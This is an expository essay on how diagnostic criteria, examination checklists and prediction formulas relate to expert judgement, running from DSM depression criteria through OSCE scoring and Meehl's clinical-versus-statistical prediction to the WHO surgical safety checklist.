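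Whether a patient meets a checklist of symptoms depends on who fills it in. STAR\*D, a large American trial of treatments for depression, admitted only outpatients who met the DSM criteria on a checklist. *Methods for quantifying the heterogeneity of psychopathology* reports that when researchers later applied the criteria to a symptom questionnaire the patients had filled in themselves, only 2,498 of 3,717 still qualified.

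### Five of nine

The nine criteria for major depression are low mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a change in appetite or weight, a change in sleep, restlessness or slowed movement, tiredness, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating or deciding, and thoughts of death or suicide. The patient must meet at least five, and one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. The number of ways to choose five or more from nine is

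126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256

Of these 256 combinations, 29 do not count because they include neither low mood nor loss of interest. They consist of five, six or seven of the other seven criteria (21 + 7 + 1). That leaves 227 ways to have major depression.

Any two patients must share at least one criterion, because two sets of five drawn from nine must overlap, but they may share only one. Suppose one patient has low mood, tiredness, guilt and poor concentration, and sleeps four hours a night. Another has lost interest in everything, is losing weight, cannot sit still and thinks about suicide, and sleeps fourteen hours. They share only the sleep criterion, which one meets by sleeping too little and the other by sleeping too much. Two people can therefore receive the same diagnosis with no specific symptom in common, as Nesse and Stein observe.

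In *Depression is not a consistent syndrome* (2015), Eiko Fried and Randolph Nesse compared the symptoms of 3,703 STAR\*D outpatients. Counting opposites such as insomnia and oversleeping separately, they found 1,030 different combinations, 501 of which occurred in only one patient. The most common combination accounted for just 1.8% of the patients. *Does One Treatment Fit All?* reports a similar spread in about 900 people with depression during or after pregnancy. On a different symptom scale, they had 365 combinations, 237 of which occurred in only one person.

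These counts show that depressed patients don't all have the same symptoms, but they don't show that depression is many illnesses. If a single disease caused each of twelve symptoms in 70% of patients, independently of the others, one would expect roughly 1,500 combinations among 3,703 patients, and only 1.4% of patients would have the most common one. Patients also usually have some symptoms in common. In the pregnancy study, more than 99% had both low mood and loss of interest.

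A stronger objection is that counting symptoms towards a threshold of five treats them as interchangeable. In *The Impact of Individual Depressive Symptoms on Impairment of Psychosocial Functioning*, Fried and Nesse (2014) examined how individual symptoms related to impairment in STAR\*D patients' daily lives. Of the differences in impairment that the symptoms could explain, low mood accounted for about 21% and oversleeping for less than 1%. A clinician therefore cannot tell from a symptom count alone whether a patient can work. Dividing depression into subtypes may not make patients more alike either. According to *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*, there are more possible ways to qualify for the melancholic subtype than for a depressive episode in general, because the subtype adds its own criteria.

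### Hyman's "epistemic prison"

Steven Hyman directed the US National Institute of Mental Health, which funds much of the world's psychiatric research, from 1996 to 2001. He found that most researchers would readily say that the DSM categories were provisional. Yet grant reviewers and journal editors almost always required them, and some researchers even judged animal models by their resemblance to a DSM disorder. Hyman writes that the categories had become an unintended "epistemic prison" because they controlled the questions researchers could ask and perhaps even imagine. He calls this reification and opens his article with Mill's remark about names and things.

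His clearest example concerns schizophrenia. Antipsychotic drugs reduce hallucinations and delusions, but many patients remain disabled because their working memory is poor and they struggle to control their thoughts and actions. The DSM-IV criteria did not mention these cognitive problems. The US Food and Drug Administration took the criteria as the profession's consensus, and held that it could not on its own recognise cognitive problems as a target for new drugs. Changing this took a series of special meetings between the institute, the agency, universities and drug companies. The omission from the criteria delayed the search for a treatment, even though scientists had promising leads.

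Hyman also describes genetic studies from the 1990s in which researchers collected only enough information about each patient to make a DSM diagnosis. This left no way to regroup the patients later if the DSM categories did not match anything in the genome. He concedes that the methods of the time were weak, so the categories may not have caused the studies to fail, but the researchers had not collected the information needed to find out.

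### Criteria as evidence and criteria as definition

In *DSM disorders and their criteria* (2017), the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler distinguishes two ways a disorder can relate to its criteria. The relation is indexical if the criteria are fallible signs of the disorder, and constitutive if having the disorder is nothing more than meeting the criteria. An electrocardiogram, for example, is an index of a heart attack. It can miss one, because a heart attack is damage to the heart muscle, not a pattern on the recording. Kendler thinks psychiatrists should also regard the criteria for depression as indexical, and he traces the mistake of treating them as constitutive to operationalism, which Bridgman had proposed for physics.

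Suppose a man has been in despair for months and can no longer work, but meets only four of the nine criteria for depression. On the indexical view, a psychiatrist can say that the criteria have missed a case of depression, but on the constitutive view that statement contradicts itself. Kendler finds the constitutive view implausible, and the history of the manual supports him. Its committees chose the criteria from a larger pool of symptoms, and symptoms they left out seem to indicate depression about as well as those they kept. They have also revised the criteria repeatedly, which would make little sense if the criteria could not be wrong.

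Kendler's comparison with heart attacks is imperfect because doctors can examine heart muscle but cannot check for depression independently of its symptoms. They were in the same position with angina pectoris in the eighteenth century, when they both recognised and defined it by its symptoms, chiefly chest pain. Over the next two centuries they connected the symptoms with diseased arteries and then with dying heart muscle, and only then could they separate the disease from its signs. A provisional definition can be a reasonable place to start, but it becomes reification if people forget that it is provisional. Kendler believes the manual's official status and success have encouraged them to forget.

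### What the lists left out

Nancy Andreasen, who had helped to write DSM-III, argued in 2007 that its success had brought about "the death of phenomenology" in the United States. By phenomenology she meant the careful description of what patients experience. She complained that students were memorising the criteria instead of learning about the many features of an illness that the criteria omitted or getting to know the patient as an individual. Nordgaard, Nielsen and colleagues (2023), in *Psychiatric comorbidity*, cite her in support of a similar account. They argue that the criteria began as "gate keepers", a minimum for making a diagnosis, but that psychiatrists have come to regard them as an almost complete description, and that textbooks that follow the lists reinforce this habit.

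Nordgaard and colleagues describe a case that shows how mistaking a list of symptoms for a disease can affect treatment. Doctors diagnosed a man with schizophrenia when he was 22, and six years later added a diagnosis of ADHD because he was restless and could not concentrate or finish simple tasks. Restlessness and poor concentration are well-known features of schizophrenia, but a doctor who knows only the listed criteria may not realise this. Nordgaard and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell which diagnosis explains the symptoms in such a case. The choice matters because doctors treat ADHD with stimulants, which some studies suggest can worsen psychosis in people with schizophrenia.

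The lists can also leave out a patient's circumstances. DSM-IV generally told clinicians not to diagnose major depression in the two months after the death of a loved one. Critics of this exception, including Kendler, argued that depression after bereavement looks like any other depression, and that it was illogical to excuse grief but not, say, divorce. Nesse and Stein accepted that removing the exception would make diagnosis more reliable, but thought it would sacrifice too much validity and common sense, because bereavement is not a mental disorder. They preferred to extend the exception to other misfortunes. DSM-5 removed it and added a note that leaves the distinction between grief and depression to clinical judgement. There are serious arguments both for putting consistency first and for putting context first.

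### ADHD in textbooks and on websites

Patients and parents learn about these categories mostly through other people's descriptions. An eleven-year-old told a researcher that ADHD was like cancer, except that it would not kill you. To qualify for the diagnosis, a child must meet six of nine criteria for inattention, six of nine for hyperactivity, or both, and also satisfy conditions on age, setting and impairment. Most of the criteria describe things a child "often" does, such as leaving a seat when expected to stay in it, and they do not mention a cause.

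In *ADHD and reification*, te Meerman, Freedman and Batstra (2022) studied how a description of behaviour comes to be treated as a disease like cancer. They deliberately chose academic textbooks, research articles, websites and videos with a lot of reifying language, coded the wording and reasoning, and added texts until they found no new kinds of reification. As they note, this method can show how writers reify ADHD, but not how often.

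Word choice was one way of presenting ADHD as a disease. The psychologist Russell Barkley told parents that ADHD, "like a meat-cleaver", had split their child's brain in half. Some writers reasoned in a circle, saying that ADHD causes trouble at school when trouble at school is part of the basis for the diagnosis. Others overstated the role of genes or left out social causes. For example, the youngest children in a class are more likely to receive the diagnosis, which suggests that adults sometimes mistake immaturity for a disorder.

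The most serious error concerned brain scans. The largest study of its kind found that some brain regions were slightly smaller on average in people diagnosed with ADHD, and the paper concluded that patients with ADHD "have altered brains". A difference in averages does not show that each patient's brain is altered. If the averages of two groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, about 42% of the group with the smaller average still have larger regions than the average person in the other group, so nobody could diagnose a child from such a measurement.

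Some of the other complaints are weaker. Te Meerman and colleagues want writers to replace "symptom" with "criterion" and to avoid the phrase "children with ADHD". Many people use these words only as shorthand, as a manager may say "satisfaction" to mean a satisfaction score. But a child who hears the shorthand has no way of knowing what it stands for.

### In defence of the lists

The introduction to DSM-IV warns against this reading. It makes "no assumption that each category of mental disorder is a completely discrete entity", nor that everyone with the same diagnosis is alike in all important ways. A guidebook to that edition calls most of the categories "valuable heuristic constructs". Hyman replies that such cautions, "if read at all", protect few users. He is probably right, since a clinic needs a diagnosis before an insurer will pay, regardless of any caution in the introduction.

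The better defence of the lists is that researchers discovered their faults by using them. Researchers in different cities could now select similar patients, so they could run joint trials of treatments, measure how common each disorder was and look for its biological causes. They found that most people with one disorder also qualify for another, that patients with the same diagnosis differ greatly, and that the boundary between disorder and normality often looks arbitrary. Patients were just as varied in 1970, before anyone could reliably count these differences, and Nesse and Stein say that the manual "revealed" many of these problems rather than causing them.

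This is only partly true of overlapping diagnoses. Nordgaard and colleagues note that the word "comorbid", used of a patient with more than one disorder, appears nowhere in DSM-III and more than 600 times in DSM-5. They cite the psychiatrist Michael First, who attributes much of the overlap to the manual's splitting of disorders into narrow categories. Researchers can inflate the overlap further if they don't apply the diagnostic rules under which one disorder can account for the symptoms of another. A large Danish study that did not apply these rules found that every mental disorder raised the risk of every other.

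On this evidence, replacing the descriptions of DSM-II with lists was justified. The earlier judgements were so inconsistent that nobody could learn much from them, and without reliable groups there would have been no good evidence about who benefits from which drug. Funders, regulators and teachers later made the mistake of treating as settled the questions that the manual's introduction had left open. Regnault also began by seeking agreement, but physicists later corrected the thermometers that passed his test. Hyman complains that psychiatric institutions made the equivalent correction hard to attempt.

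### Dimensions, biomarkers and the next manual

One alternative is to replace categories with scales, so that a patient has more or less of a problem instead of having or lacking a disorder. *Problem-sustaining patterns* (Voerman, Strijbos and colleagues, 2025) describes the yes-or-no view as itself a form of reification, because clinicians may need to draw a line between sadness and depression where none exists in nature. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) groups symptoms by how strongly they correlate and places narrow groups, such as fear and distress, under broader ones. The World Health Organization's current manual, ICD-11, already uses a dimensional model for personality disorders. DSM-5 has one too, but only as an alternative to its older categories, as *Wherefrom and Whither PD?* recounts.

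Scales avoid arbitrary cut-offs, but people can reify a dimension as easily as a category. HiTOP groups symptoms by their correlations, much as Spearman derived *g* from correlations among tests, so Thomson's objection to inferring a single cause from correlations applies to both.

The National Institute of Mental Health launched its Research Domain Criteria, a biological framework for research, in 2009. Researchers using it study functions such as responses to threat or reward at several levels, from genes to behaviour. They may group patients who share, for example, a strong response in the amygdala, whatever their diagnoses. Clinicians do not use the framework to diagnose, and biological tests are still far from replacing interviews. About 27% of people with depression have raised levels of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, and seem to do better on certain antidepressants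 than on the most commonly prescribed kind. People in the top tenth for genetic risk of schizophrenia have 2.3 times the usual odds of the diagnosis, but since only about 1% of all people develop schizophrenia, about 98% of this high-risk group never will.

The American Psychiatric Association now proposes to combine several of these approaches. It set up a committee on the manual's future in 2024 and published five papers in January 2026, summarised in its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026). A full assessment would have four parts: the patient's circumstances and daily functioning, biological factors, diagnoses as specific as the evidence allows, and features such as anxiety that cut across diagnoses. A doctor in an emergency ward could record "psychosis" without specifying the disorder. In the committee's example, a patient has prolonged grief disorder, post-traumatic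 stress disorder and alcohol use disorder, and the record also covers a low income, the threat of losing a job, childhood abuse, irritable bowel syndrome and an overactive amygdala.

WBHM (2026) reported that the manual would become "a living document" online, with no fixed date for its next version. The committee also suggested changing "Statistical" in the title to "Scientific". The association had not settled on a name in January, but by May its newspaper, Psychiatric News (2026), reported that the manual would be renamed.

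*The DSM needs more than revision* (May 2026) warns that refining the present system may make it more complex without making it more useful. It recommends using a few broad categories as a starting point for conversation with the patient. An article in Psychiatric Times (2026) criticizes the committee for largely ignoring validity, the question of whether the diagnoses are real. The committee accepts that DSM categories are not natural kinds, but argues that clinicians cannot wait for perfect knowledge before they diagnose anyone.

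Aftab, writing at Psychiatry at the Margins, welcomes much of the plan but objects that it has no section for psychological factors such as personality. He also wants two easy changes. The manual should explain the reason for each threshold, including those that rest on a committee's best guess. It should also show how much evidence supports each diagnosis, because at present readers would suppose that disruptive mood dysregulation disorder is as well established as schizophrenia.

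## Clinical examinations and clinical prediction: itemised scores against experts

Psychiatrists adopted lists of criteria because their unaided diagnoses differed too much. Medical schools adopted checklists for much the same reason, so that a student's result would depend less on who was examining. But when researchers compared checklists with examiners' overall ratings, the ratings usually did at least as well. Psychologists have also compared clinicians' forecasts with simple formulas, and the formulas have hardly ever done worse. The two findings seem to conflict on whether itemised scores should replace experts.

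### Two ways to mark a station

Ronald Harden and colleagues proposed the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, in the early 1970s. Students go round a circuit of timed stations and perform one task at each, such as questioning a patient with heartburn. The patient is usually an actor who has learned to tell every student the same story.

Experts write the checklist before the exam. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (Khan and Khan, 2025) describes a Saudi medical college where panels agreed on the steps a student should perform at each station. An examiner then recorded which steps each student performed, and the score was the sum. Experts often set the pass mark in advance too. In the Angoff method, they imagine a student who is only just competent and estimate the chance that this student would perform each step. If their estimates for three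 steps are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the student would perform 1.8 of the three on average, so the pass mark is 60%.

An overall rating leaves both decisions to the examiner, who watches the whole encounter and grades it. In Khan and Khan's examination, the grades ran from 1 for unsatisfactory to 5 for excellent. The examiner can give credit for a good question that no panel thought of, but a confident manner can also sway the examiner. On many of the "global rating scales" in this research, the examiner gives several broad grades, for example for knowledge, communication and empathy, so these scales fall between a single overall judgement and a rubric.

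The two scores usually agree fairly well. Mahmoud (2023), in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings*, reports a correlation of 0.86 for 71 students in Riyadh. But agreement varies widely between stations. Across Khan and Khan's twenty stations, checklist scores accounted for between 35% and 87% of the variance in the overall ratings. The lowest figure came from a station where the average score was 98%, which left little variation for the ratings to match. In Riyadh, as is common in these studies, the same examiner gave both scores, so some of the agreement may only show that examiners are consistent with themselves.

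### When the examiners did better

Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998) separated the two methods more carefully in *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*. Fifty-three trainee surgeons with one to six years of postgraduate training performed simulated operations on bench models at eight 15-minute stations. At each station, one qualified surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave an overall rating, while a second gave only an overall rating.

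If the examination measures general skill, a candidate who does well at one station should do fairly well at the others. Cronbach's alpha measures this consistency, normally on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.85 for ratings given alone and 0.89 for ratings given after a checklist. By the usual formula for lengthening a test, a checklist examination would need about twelve stations to be as consistent as eight stations with ratings alone. The checklists also accounted for 58% of the variance in the candidates' level of training, which rose to 71% when the researchers added ratings from the surgeon who had filled in the checklist. They concluded that filling in a checklist first did not improve the ratings.

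*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared students on clinical placements, residents training in family medicine and qualified family physicians. According to Mahmoud, the physicians scored significantly higher than the other two groups on overall ratings but significantly lower than both on the checklists.

The usual explanation is that the checklists rewarded thoroughness. Beginners collect a lot of information in no particular order and hope that a diagnosis will emerge, while experienced doctors go quickly to the likely causes and skip whatever is irrelevant to them. Suppose a checklist gives one mark for each of twenty questions. A student who has memorised all twenty gets full marks, but a physician who recognises the problem after eight well-chosen questions and spends the remaining time discussing treatment gets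 40%.

Students adapt to whichever score they expect. Mahmoud describes a study by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist asked many closed questions to gather facts, and did better on the checklist than on the overall rating. Those who expected an overall rating asked more open questions, put more effort into their relationship with the patient, and did better on the rating. A school that marks by checklist may therefore be training its students to interview like beginners, even if none of them is trying to cheat.

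Defenders of checklists could still say that two people will agree more readily on whether a student took a step than on whether the student was good. A systematic review by Ilgen and colleagues (2015), which Sherbino summarises in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86*, tested this against 45 studies with 1,819 learners. It compared three kinds of reliability:

| Agreement between | Overall ratings | Checklists |
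|---|---|---|
| Different raters of the same performance | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Items on the same form | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Different stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Checklists had almost no advantage in agreement between raters, where one would most expect it. The ratings' lead on the other two rows should be treated with some caution, because an examiner who likes a candidate may give high marks under every heading, which would raise agreement between items without making the scores more accurate. The figures for agreement between items also come from only a handful of studies. The review left out examinations with actors and dealt almost entirely with technical skills, so it supports Regehr's result more strongly than that of Hodges and colleagues.

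A final examination in Rwanda shows how hard it is to interpret a disagreement between checklist scores and examiners' overall ratings. Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores*, compared the two methods for 36 students at fifteen stations. The students' totals on the two methods correlated at 0.92. With a pass mark of 64.4%, no student failed any station on the checklist, but six of the 540 performances failed on the overall rating. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the ratings discriminate better. They may, but the study has no other evidence that those six performances were inadequate, and a higher pass mark would have produced checklist failures too. Each examiner also completed the checklist before giving the rating, so the ratings were not independent of the checklist scores.

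The students averaged 94% on the ratings and 84% on the checklists, which the paper also counts in the ratings' favour. But the two percentages are not on the same scale, because the researchers converted a "pass" into 100%, a "borderline" into 60% and a "fail" into 20%. A student who was merely adequate at every station would have scored 100% on the ratings.

Schneider, Stricker and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of shared examiners in *Abdominal ultrasound performance assessment*. They placed two assessors at each station in Bern, one with a detailed, task-specific form and the other with a short general form. Among 80 students, the short form was more consistent (an alpha of 0.80 against 0.70) and would have needed ten stations instead of thirteen to reach a common standard for pass-or-fail decisions. But both forms used graded ratings, and 23 of the 25 assessors were trained tutors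 not far ahead of the students. The study is therefore better evidence about form length than about expert judgement.

Expert ratings have faults of their own. In *Significance of experts' overall ratings for medical student competence*, Troncon (2006) reports how experienced physicians in Brazil rated 36 students on questioning patients about digestive complaints. The ratings correlated at 0.40 with scores on the whole checklist, but at only 0.07 with scores on the few items that covered the most important questions for each case. Most students had asked most of these questions, so scores on those items varied little, and a sample this small could easily have missed a correlation of 0.3. Even so, if the examiners were not rewarding the most important questions, a medical school should want to know what they were rewarding.

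### When the formulas did better

Research on prediction started with prisoners. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois, which Grove and Meehl (1996) describe in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Burgess listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, offence and previous convictions, and counted how many of them experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts from whatever they thought relevant. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. They also declined to make a forecast for a sizable share of the men, whereas the count produced one for every man.

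In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' marks after interviewing them and reading their test results, personality inventories and an eight-page form about their lives. A formula used only the students' school marks and an aptitude test score. It predicted women's marks about as well as the counsellors did, and men's marks better.

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty such studies and counted one as a win for the clinicians. After a critic corrected the analysis of that study, the statistical method had done at least as well as the clinicians in all of them.

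Meehl asked only how to combine the facts once somebody has collected them. A clinician may combine them by thinking them over or discussing them at a case conference, while a formula combines them in a fixed way that anyone can repeat. The facts can be test scores or a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn. One formula that Grove and Meehl discuss even used psychiatrists' opinions on whether a patient had an anal or an oral character.

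*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) gathered 136 studies, published in English since the 1920s, that compared the two methods. They covered diagnosis, response to treatment, success in training, violence and bankruptcy, among other subjects. In a preliminary count, Grove and Meehl counted one method as more accurate only if the difference was about as large as that between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By that standard, formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians in 8, and neither in the other 64. The final paper reports that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

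Clinicians had an advantage in most of these studies, because they had all the information that went into the formula and usually more. Experience and training made little or no difference to how well they did. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians excel, but the eight studies in which clinicians did better than the formula had nothing obvious in common. Some of those results were probably due to chance, and in others the extra information may have helped.

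The formulas don't have to be sophisticated. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, among others, showed in the 1970s that a formula which gives every fact the same weight predicts nearly as well as one with the best possible weights. A small calculation shows why. Take two facts, *x* and *y*, each scaled to a variance of 1 and scored so that a high value is a good sign, and suppose they correlate at 0.5. Suppose too that the best formula is 2*x* + *y*, but a lazy statistician uses *x* + *y*. The two totals have variances of 7 and 3 and a covariance of 4.5, so the correlation between them is

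4.5 ÷ √(7 × 3) = 0.98

If the best formula correlates with the outcome at 0.60, one that halves the weight of the more important fact still correlates with it at 0.60 × 0.98, or 0.59. The loss is larger when the facts correlate less with each other or the weights are further off, and in Grove and Meehl's data unweighted sums did somewhat worse than properly weighted ones. Someone also has to choose relevant facts and know whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome, and Burgess relied on experts for that.

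Clinicians have raised many objections to these results, most often that statistics describe groups whereas a clinician treats a unique person. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a patient who asks a doctor how often an operation succeeds and how many people die of it. If the doctor answered that the patient was unique and should not want to be a mere statistic, the patient would be right to feel cheated. Another objection is that a formula from one clinic may not suit another. It may lose some accuracy, but the clinicians at the second clinic have usually never checked their own accuracy.

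### Who decides which side was right

When a psychiatrist and a formula make different predictions about whether a prisoner will break parole, the prisoner's conduct shows within a few years which was right. This makes the prediction studies persuasive, because a wrong forecast counts as a miss however wise the psychiatrist's reasoning sounded.

Unlike studies of clinical prediction, studies of clinical examinations have no later event that shows who was right when a checklist and an experienced examiner disagree about a student. Experts choose the steps on the checklist, set the pass mark and give the overall ratings. A defender of the checklist can argue only that other experts, on reflection, would agree with it, or that competence means completing the steps. The second argument redefines the construct to suit the measure, as a strict operationalist would.

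Physicians' lower checklist scores in the study by Hodges and colleagues fit two explanations. Most people conclude that the checklists were poor, because they assume that qualified physicians are more competent than students. But someone who trusted the checklists could conclude that physicians grow careless and skip questions that would occasionally reveal something serious. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to follow the doctors' patients and count missed diagnoses.

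Regehr and colleagues also relied on seniority by using level of training as a standard, but seniority is not always a reliable sign of skill. Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013) cite an earlier finding that skill at heart ultrasound was unrelated to length of training or to the number of scans a doctor had performed.

One dispute has largely ended and the other has continued for decades because only the first had an independent outcome. That difference does not quite explain why the experts lost one and tended to win the other, and several cases show what the explanation is missing.

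In 1941 Wittman compared a prognosis scale with psychiatrists' forecasts of how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electric shock treatment. The staff themselves judged the outcome at a meeting after the treatment ended. Across the 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%, so a standard that depends on experts does not always favour them. Grove and Meehl suspect that knowledge of the forecasts influenced the final judgements, which would have helped the psychiatrists. An outcome can therefore be a judgement and still be a fair test, provided that it is separate from the judgement being tested. In this study, the staff decided whether patients had recovered after seeing the results of the treatment.

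In Regehr's study, the researchers watched the surgeons work and also obtained independent evaluations of the results of the simulated operations. The overall ratings agreed with these evaluations better than the checklists did, much as they had with level of training. This is the best evidence in the examination research that examiners see something the checklists miss. It also shows that experts can do better than itemised scores when both are judged against an outside standard. A course in emergency care provided weaker evidence of the same kind. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (2014) reports that a written test of knowledge correlated at 0.27 with the overall rating and at 0.14 with the checklist, but with 142 candidates a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

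Some checklists do well even when there is no outcome to check them against. Nielsen and colleagues, in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, asked 45 doctors to scan the same healthy man's heart. An expert scored the recordings without knowing who had made them. Both the overall rating and the checklist distinguished interns, residents and consultants, and they correlated almost equally with the doctors' level (0.76 and 0.74). When a second expert rescored ten of the recordings, agreement between the two experts was 0.95 for the checklist totals but only 0.61 for the overall ratings.

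This checklist differed from the ones that penalised family physicians. It covered the images a doctor had produced, so nobody lost marks for working quickly, and the expert graded each feature of each image from 1 to 5 instead of ticking boxes. Agreement was high partly because missing images scored 0, and two experts can hardly disagree about whether an image is there. When the researchers compared average marks instead of totals, agreement fell to 0.66, close to that of the overall ratings.

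Experts can also improve a checklist by shortening it. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (2014), Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues had four clinicians review checklists of about twenty items for each of six cases and pick out the items that helped distinguish between possible diagnoses. They then scored 155 students on both the full and the shortened lists. The actors who filled in the lists were more accurate on the shorter ones (a kappa of 0.84 against 0.75), and the scores were more reliable (0.92 against 0.80). Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that students can perform the other items without thinking, so marks for them reflect something other than clinical reasoning. Messick called this construct-irrelevant variance, and the clinicians removed it by judging which items to keep.

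In both these studies, part of the better checklist's advantage was its reliability. If two methods seem equally valid, a school may reasonably choose the more reliable one. But, as with Regnault's thermometers, consistency alone can't show that a checklist score is correct for a student whom the examiners think incompetent.

The remaining difference between the two bodies of research is that a prediction formula replaces only the combining of facts, whereas a checklist of done and not done also restricts what the examiner can record. Psychiatrists can grade their observations as finely as they like before these go into a formula. An examiner using a checklist can record that a student asked about pain, but not that the question came at the right moment or that the student listened to the answer, and no method of adding up the items can recover that information.

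The findings on examinations and prediction conflict much less than they first appear to. In Regehr's examination, surgeons gave trainees a separate overall rating at each of eight stations, and the researchers combined the eight ratings by arithmetic. The winning method was in effect a simple formula applied to expert judgements, much like Wittman's scale. The study did not test whether one examiner who watched all eight stations and then judged the whole performance would have done better than the sum, but the research on prediction suggests not.

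### Where to replace the expert

A formula should normally replace the expert's final step of combining facts if the same kind of decision comes up often, someone has recorded how earlier cases turned out, and the formula has done at least as well as the experts on those cases. Decisions about parole, admission to courses and the choice between established treatments often meet these conditions. Using a formula can also save money. Meehl once estimated that deciding about a patient at a case conference in a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

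A clinic that uses a formula in this way can tally the formula's hits and misses, and Grove and Meehl think a few hundred cases would be enough to see whether it works there. Using the formula becomes reification if the clinic stops counting because the formula has already been "validated" somewhere else.

An expert sometimes knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, for instance that a prisoner with a long record of burglary has just lost the use of his legs. Nobody should follow the formula in such a case. But clinicians in most of the studies were free to use extra facts like this, and they still did not predict better than the formula. Either such facts are rare, or clinicians believe they have found one far more often than they have. An institution could let experts override the formula but require them to record each override, so that it can later check whether the expert or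 the formula was right.

Grove and Meehl object to clinicians' frequent proposal to "use both methods", because the two can disagree. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school can't both admit and reject the applicant. It needs to decide in advance which prediction to follow. A weighted average of the two would also work, because it is itself a formula.

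Experts' observations are worth keeping in examinations, but one examiner's rating is unreliable, so it makes sense to collect ratings from several examiners across many stations and combine them by a fixed rule. Checklists are most useful for steps that every competent doctor would take, and least useful where good doctors differ in their approach. According to *Competence by Design* (2024), Canadian specialist examinations have moved from checklists to overall ratings to reward thoughtful answers over complete ones, though rewarding completeness may suit more junior learners.

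Others would keep more of the checklist. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend a weighted combination of the checklist score and the overall rating. Khan and Khan would let the checklist decide who passes at stations where the two disagree most, and use the overall rating only for borderline students. Their proposal is easier to defend if a student appeals, but it gives the checklist the most authority where there is most reason to question whether it measures the right thing.

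Even in prediction, somebody has to judge whether the recorded outcome is the one that matters. A parole board wants to know who will commit another crime, but its records show who was caught breaking the conditions of release, which depends partly on how closely parole officers were watching. A formula that predicts those records better than three psychiatrists may therefore be partly predicting which men the officers will watch.

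## The surgical safety checklist: a completed form and a completed check

A hospital's records show which safety checks somebody ticked, just as a parole board's records show which men the officers caught. Since 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) has asked surgical teams to go through a short checklist aloud at every operation. The checklist reminds the team of steps that everyone in the room already accepts, and unlike the checklists in medical examinations, it doesn't score anybody. Hospitals and health ministries also wanted to know whether teams were using it, and the easiest way to find out was to count completed forms. A completed form, like the log of an AI agent's steps, is an *evaluation trace*, the record that a check leaves behind.

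### Three pauses

The original checklist has 19 items, and the team stops three times to go through them. At the sign-in, before the anaesthetic, at least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm aloud who the patient is, what operation the patient has agreed to and where on the body it will be done. They check that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. They also mention any allergy, airway problem or risk of losing more than half a litre of blood.

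At the time-out, just before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient, site and procedure again. The surgeon describes the critical steps and the likely blood loss, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise their concerns. Someone confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. At the sign-out, before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms the count of needles, sponges and instruments and the label on any specimen, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

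Some of these items prevent harm directly. For example, a count can reveal that a sponge is still inside the patient. Others share information, so an anaesthetist who hears that the surgeon expects heavy bleeding can have blood ready. The introductions are meant to make it easier to speak up, because operating rooms are hierarchical. A nurse who has just said her name to the whole room may find it easier to say that this is the wrong knee. Vogts, Hannam and colleagues (2011), in *Compliance and quality in administration of a surgical safety checklist*, call the introductions arguably the most important of the measures that help a team communicate. The items meant to share information or encourage people to speak can't work if a nurse ticks them in silence.

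### Eight hospitals

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before its introduction and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication from 11.0% to 7.0%. Both results remained statistically significant whichever hospital the researchers left out.

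The study had no comparison hospitals, so anything else that changed in those months could have contributed to the results. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year and argued that no ordinary trend would produce the results so quickly. They could not exclude a Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know someone is studying them.

It is less clear how the checklist helped. The researchers tracked six basic safety measures, including timely antibiotics and a sponge count. Teams took all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards. Memory and habit had evidently been poor safeguards, which is a strong reason to prompt people. But staff at one hospital took all six measures for 94% of patients both before and after, and complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Perhaps the conversations helped, or perhaps something other than the checklist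 did. The researchers could not tell, because they had not measured how often teams actually introduced themselves or held the briefings.

### A whole province

The WHO estimated that worldwide use of the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks of the study. From July 2010, the health ministry in Ontario, Canada, made hospitals publish how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations at 101 hospitals in a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist with 106,370 in a three-month period afterwards.

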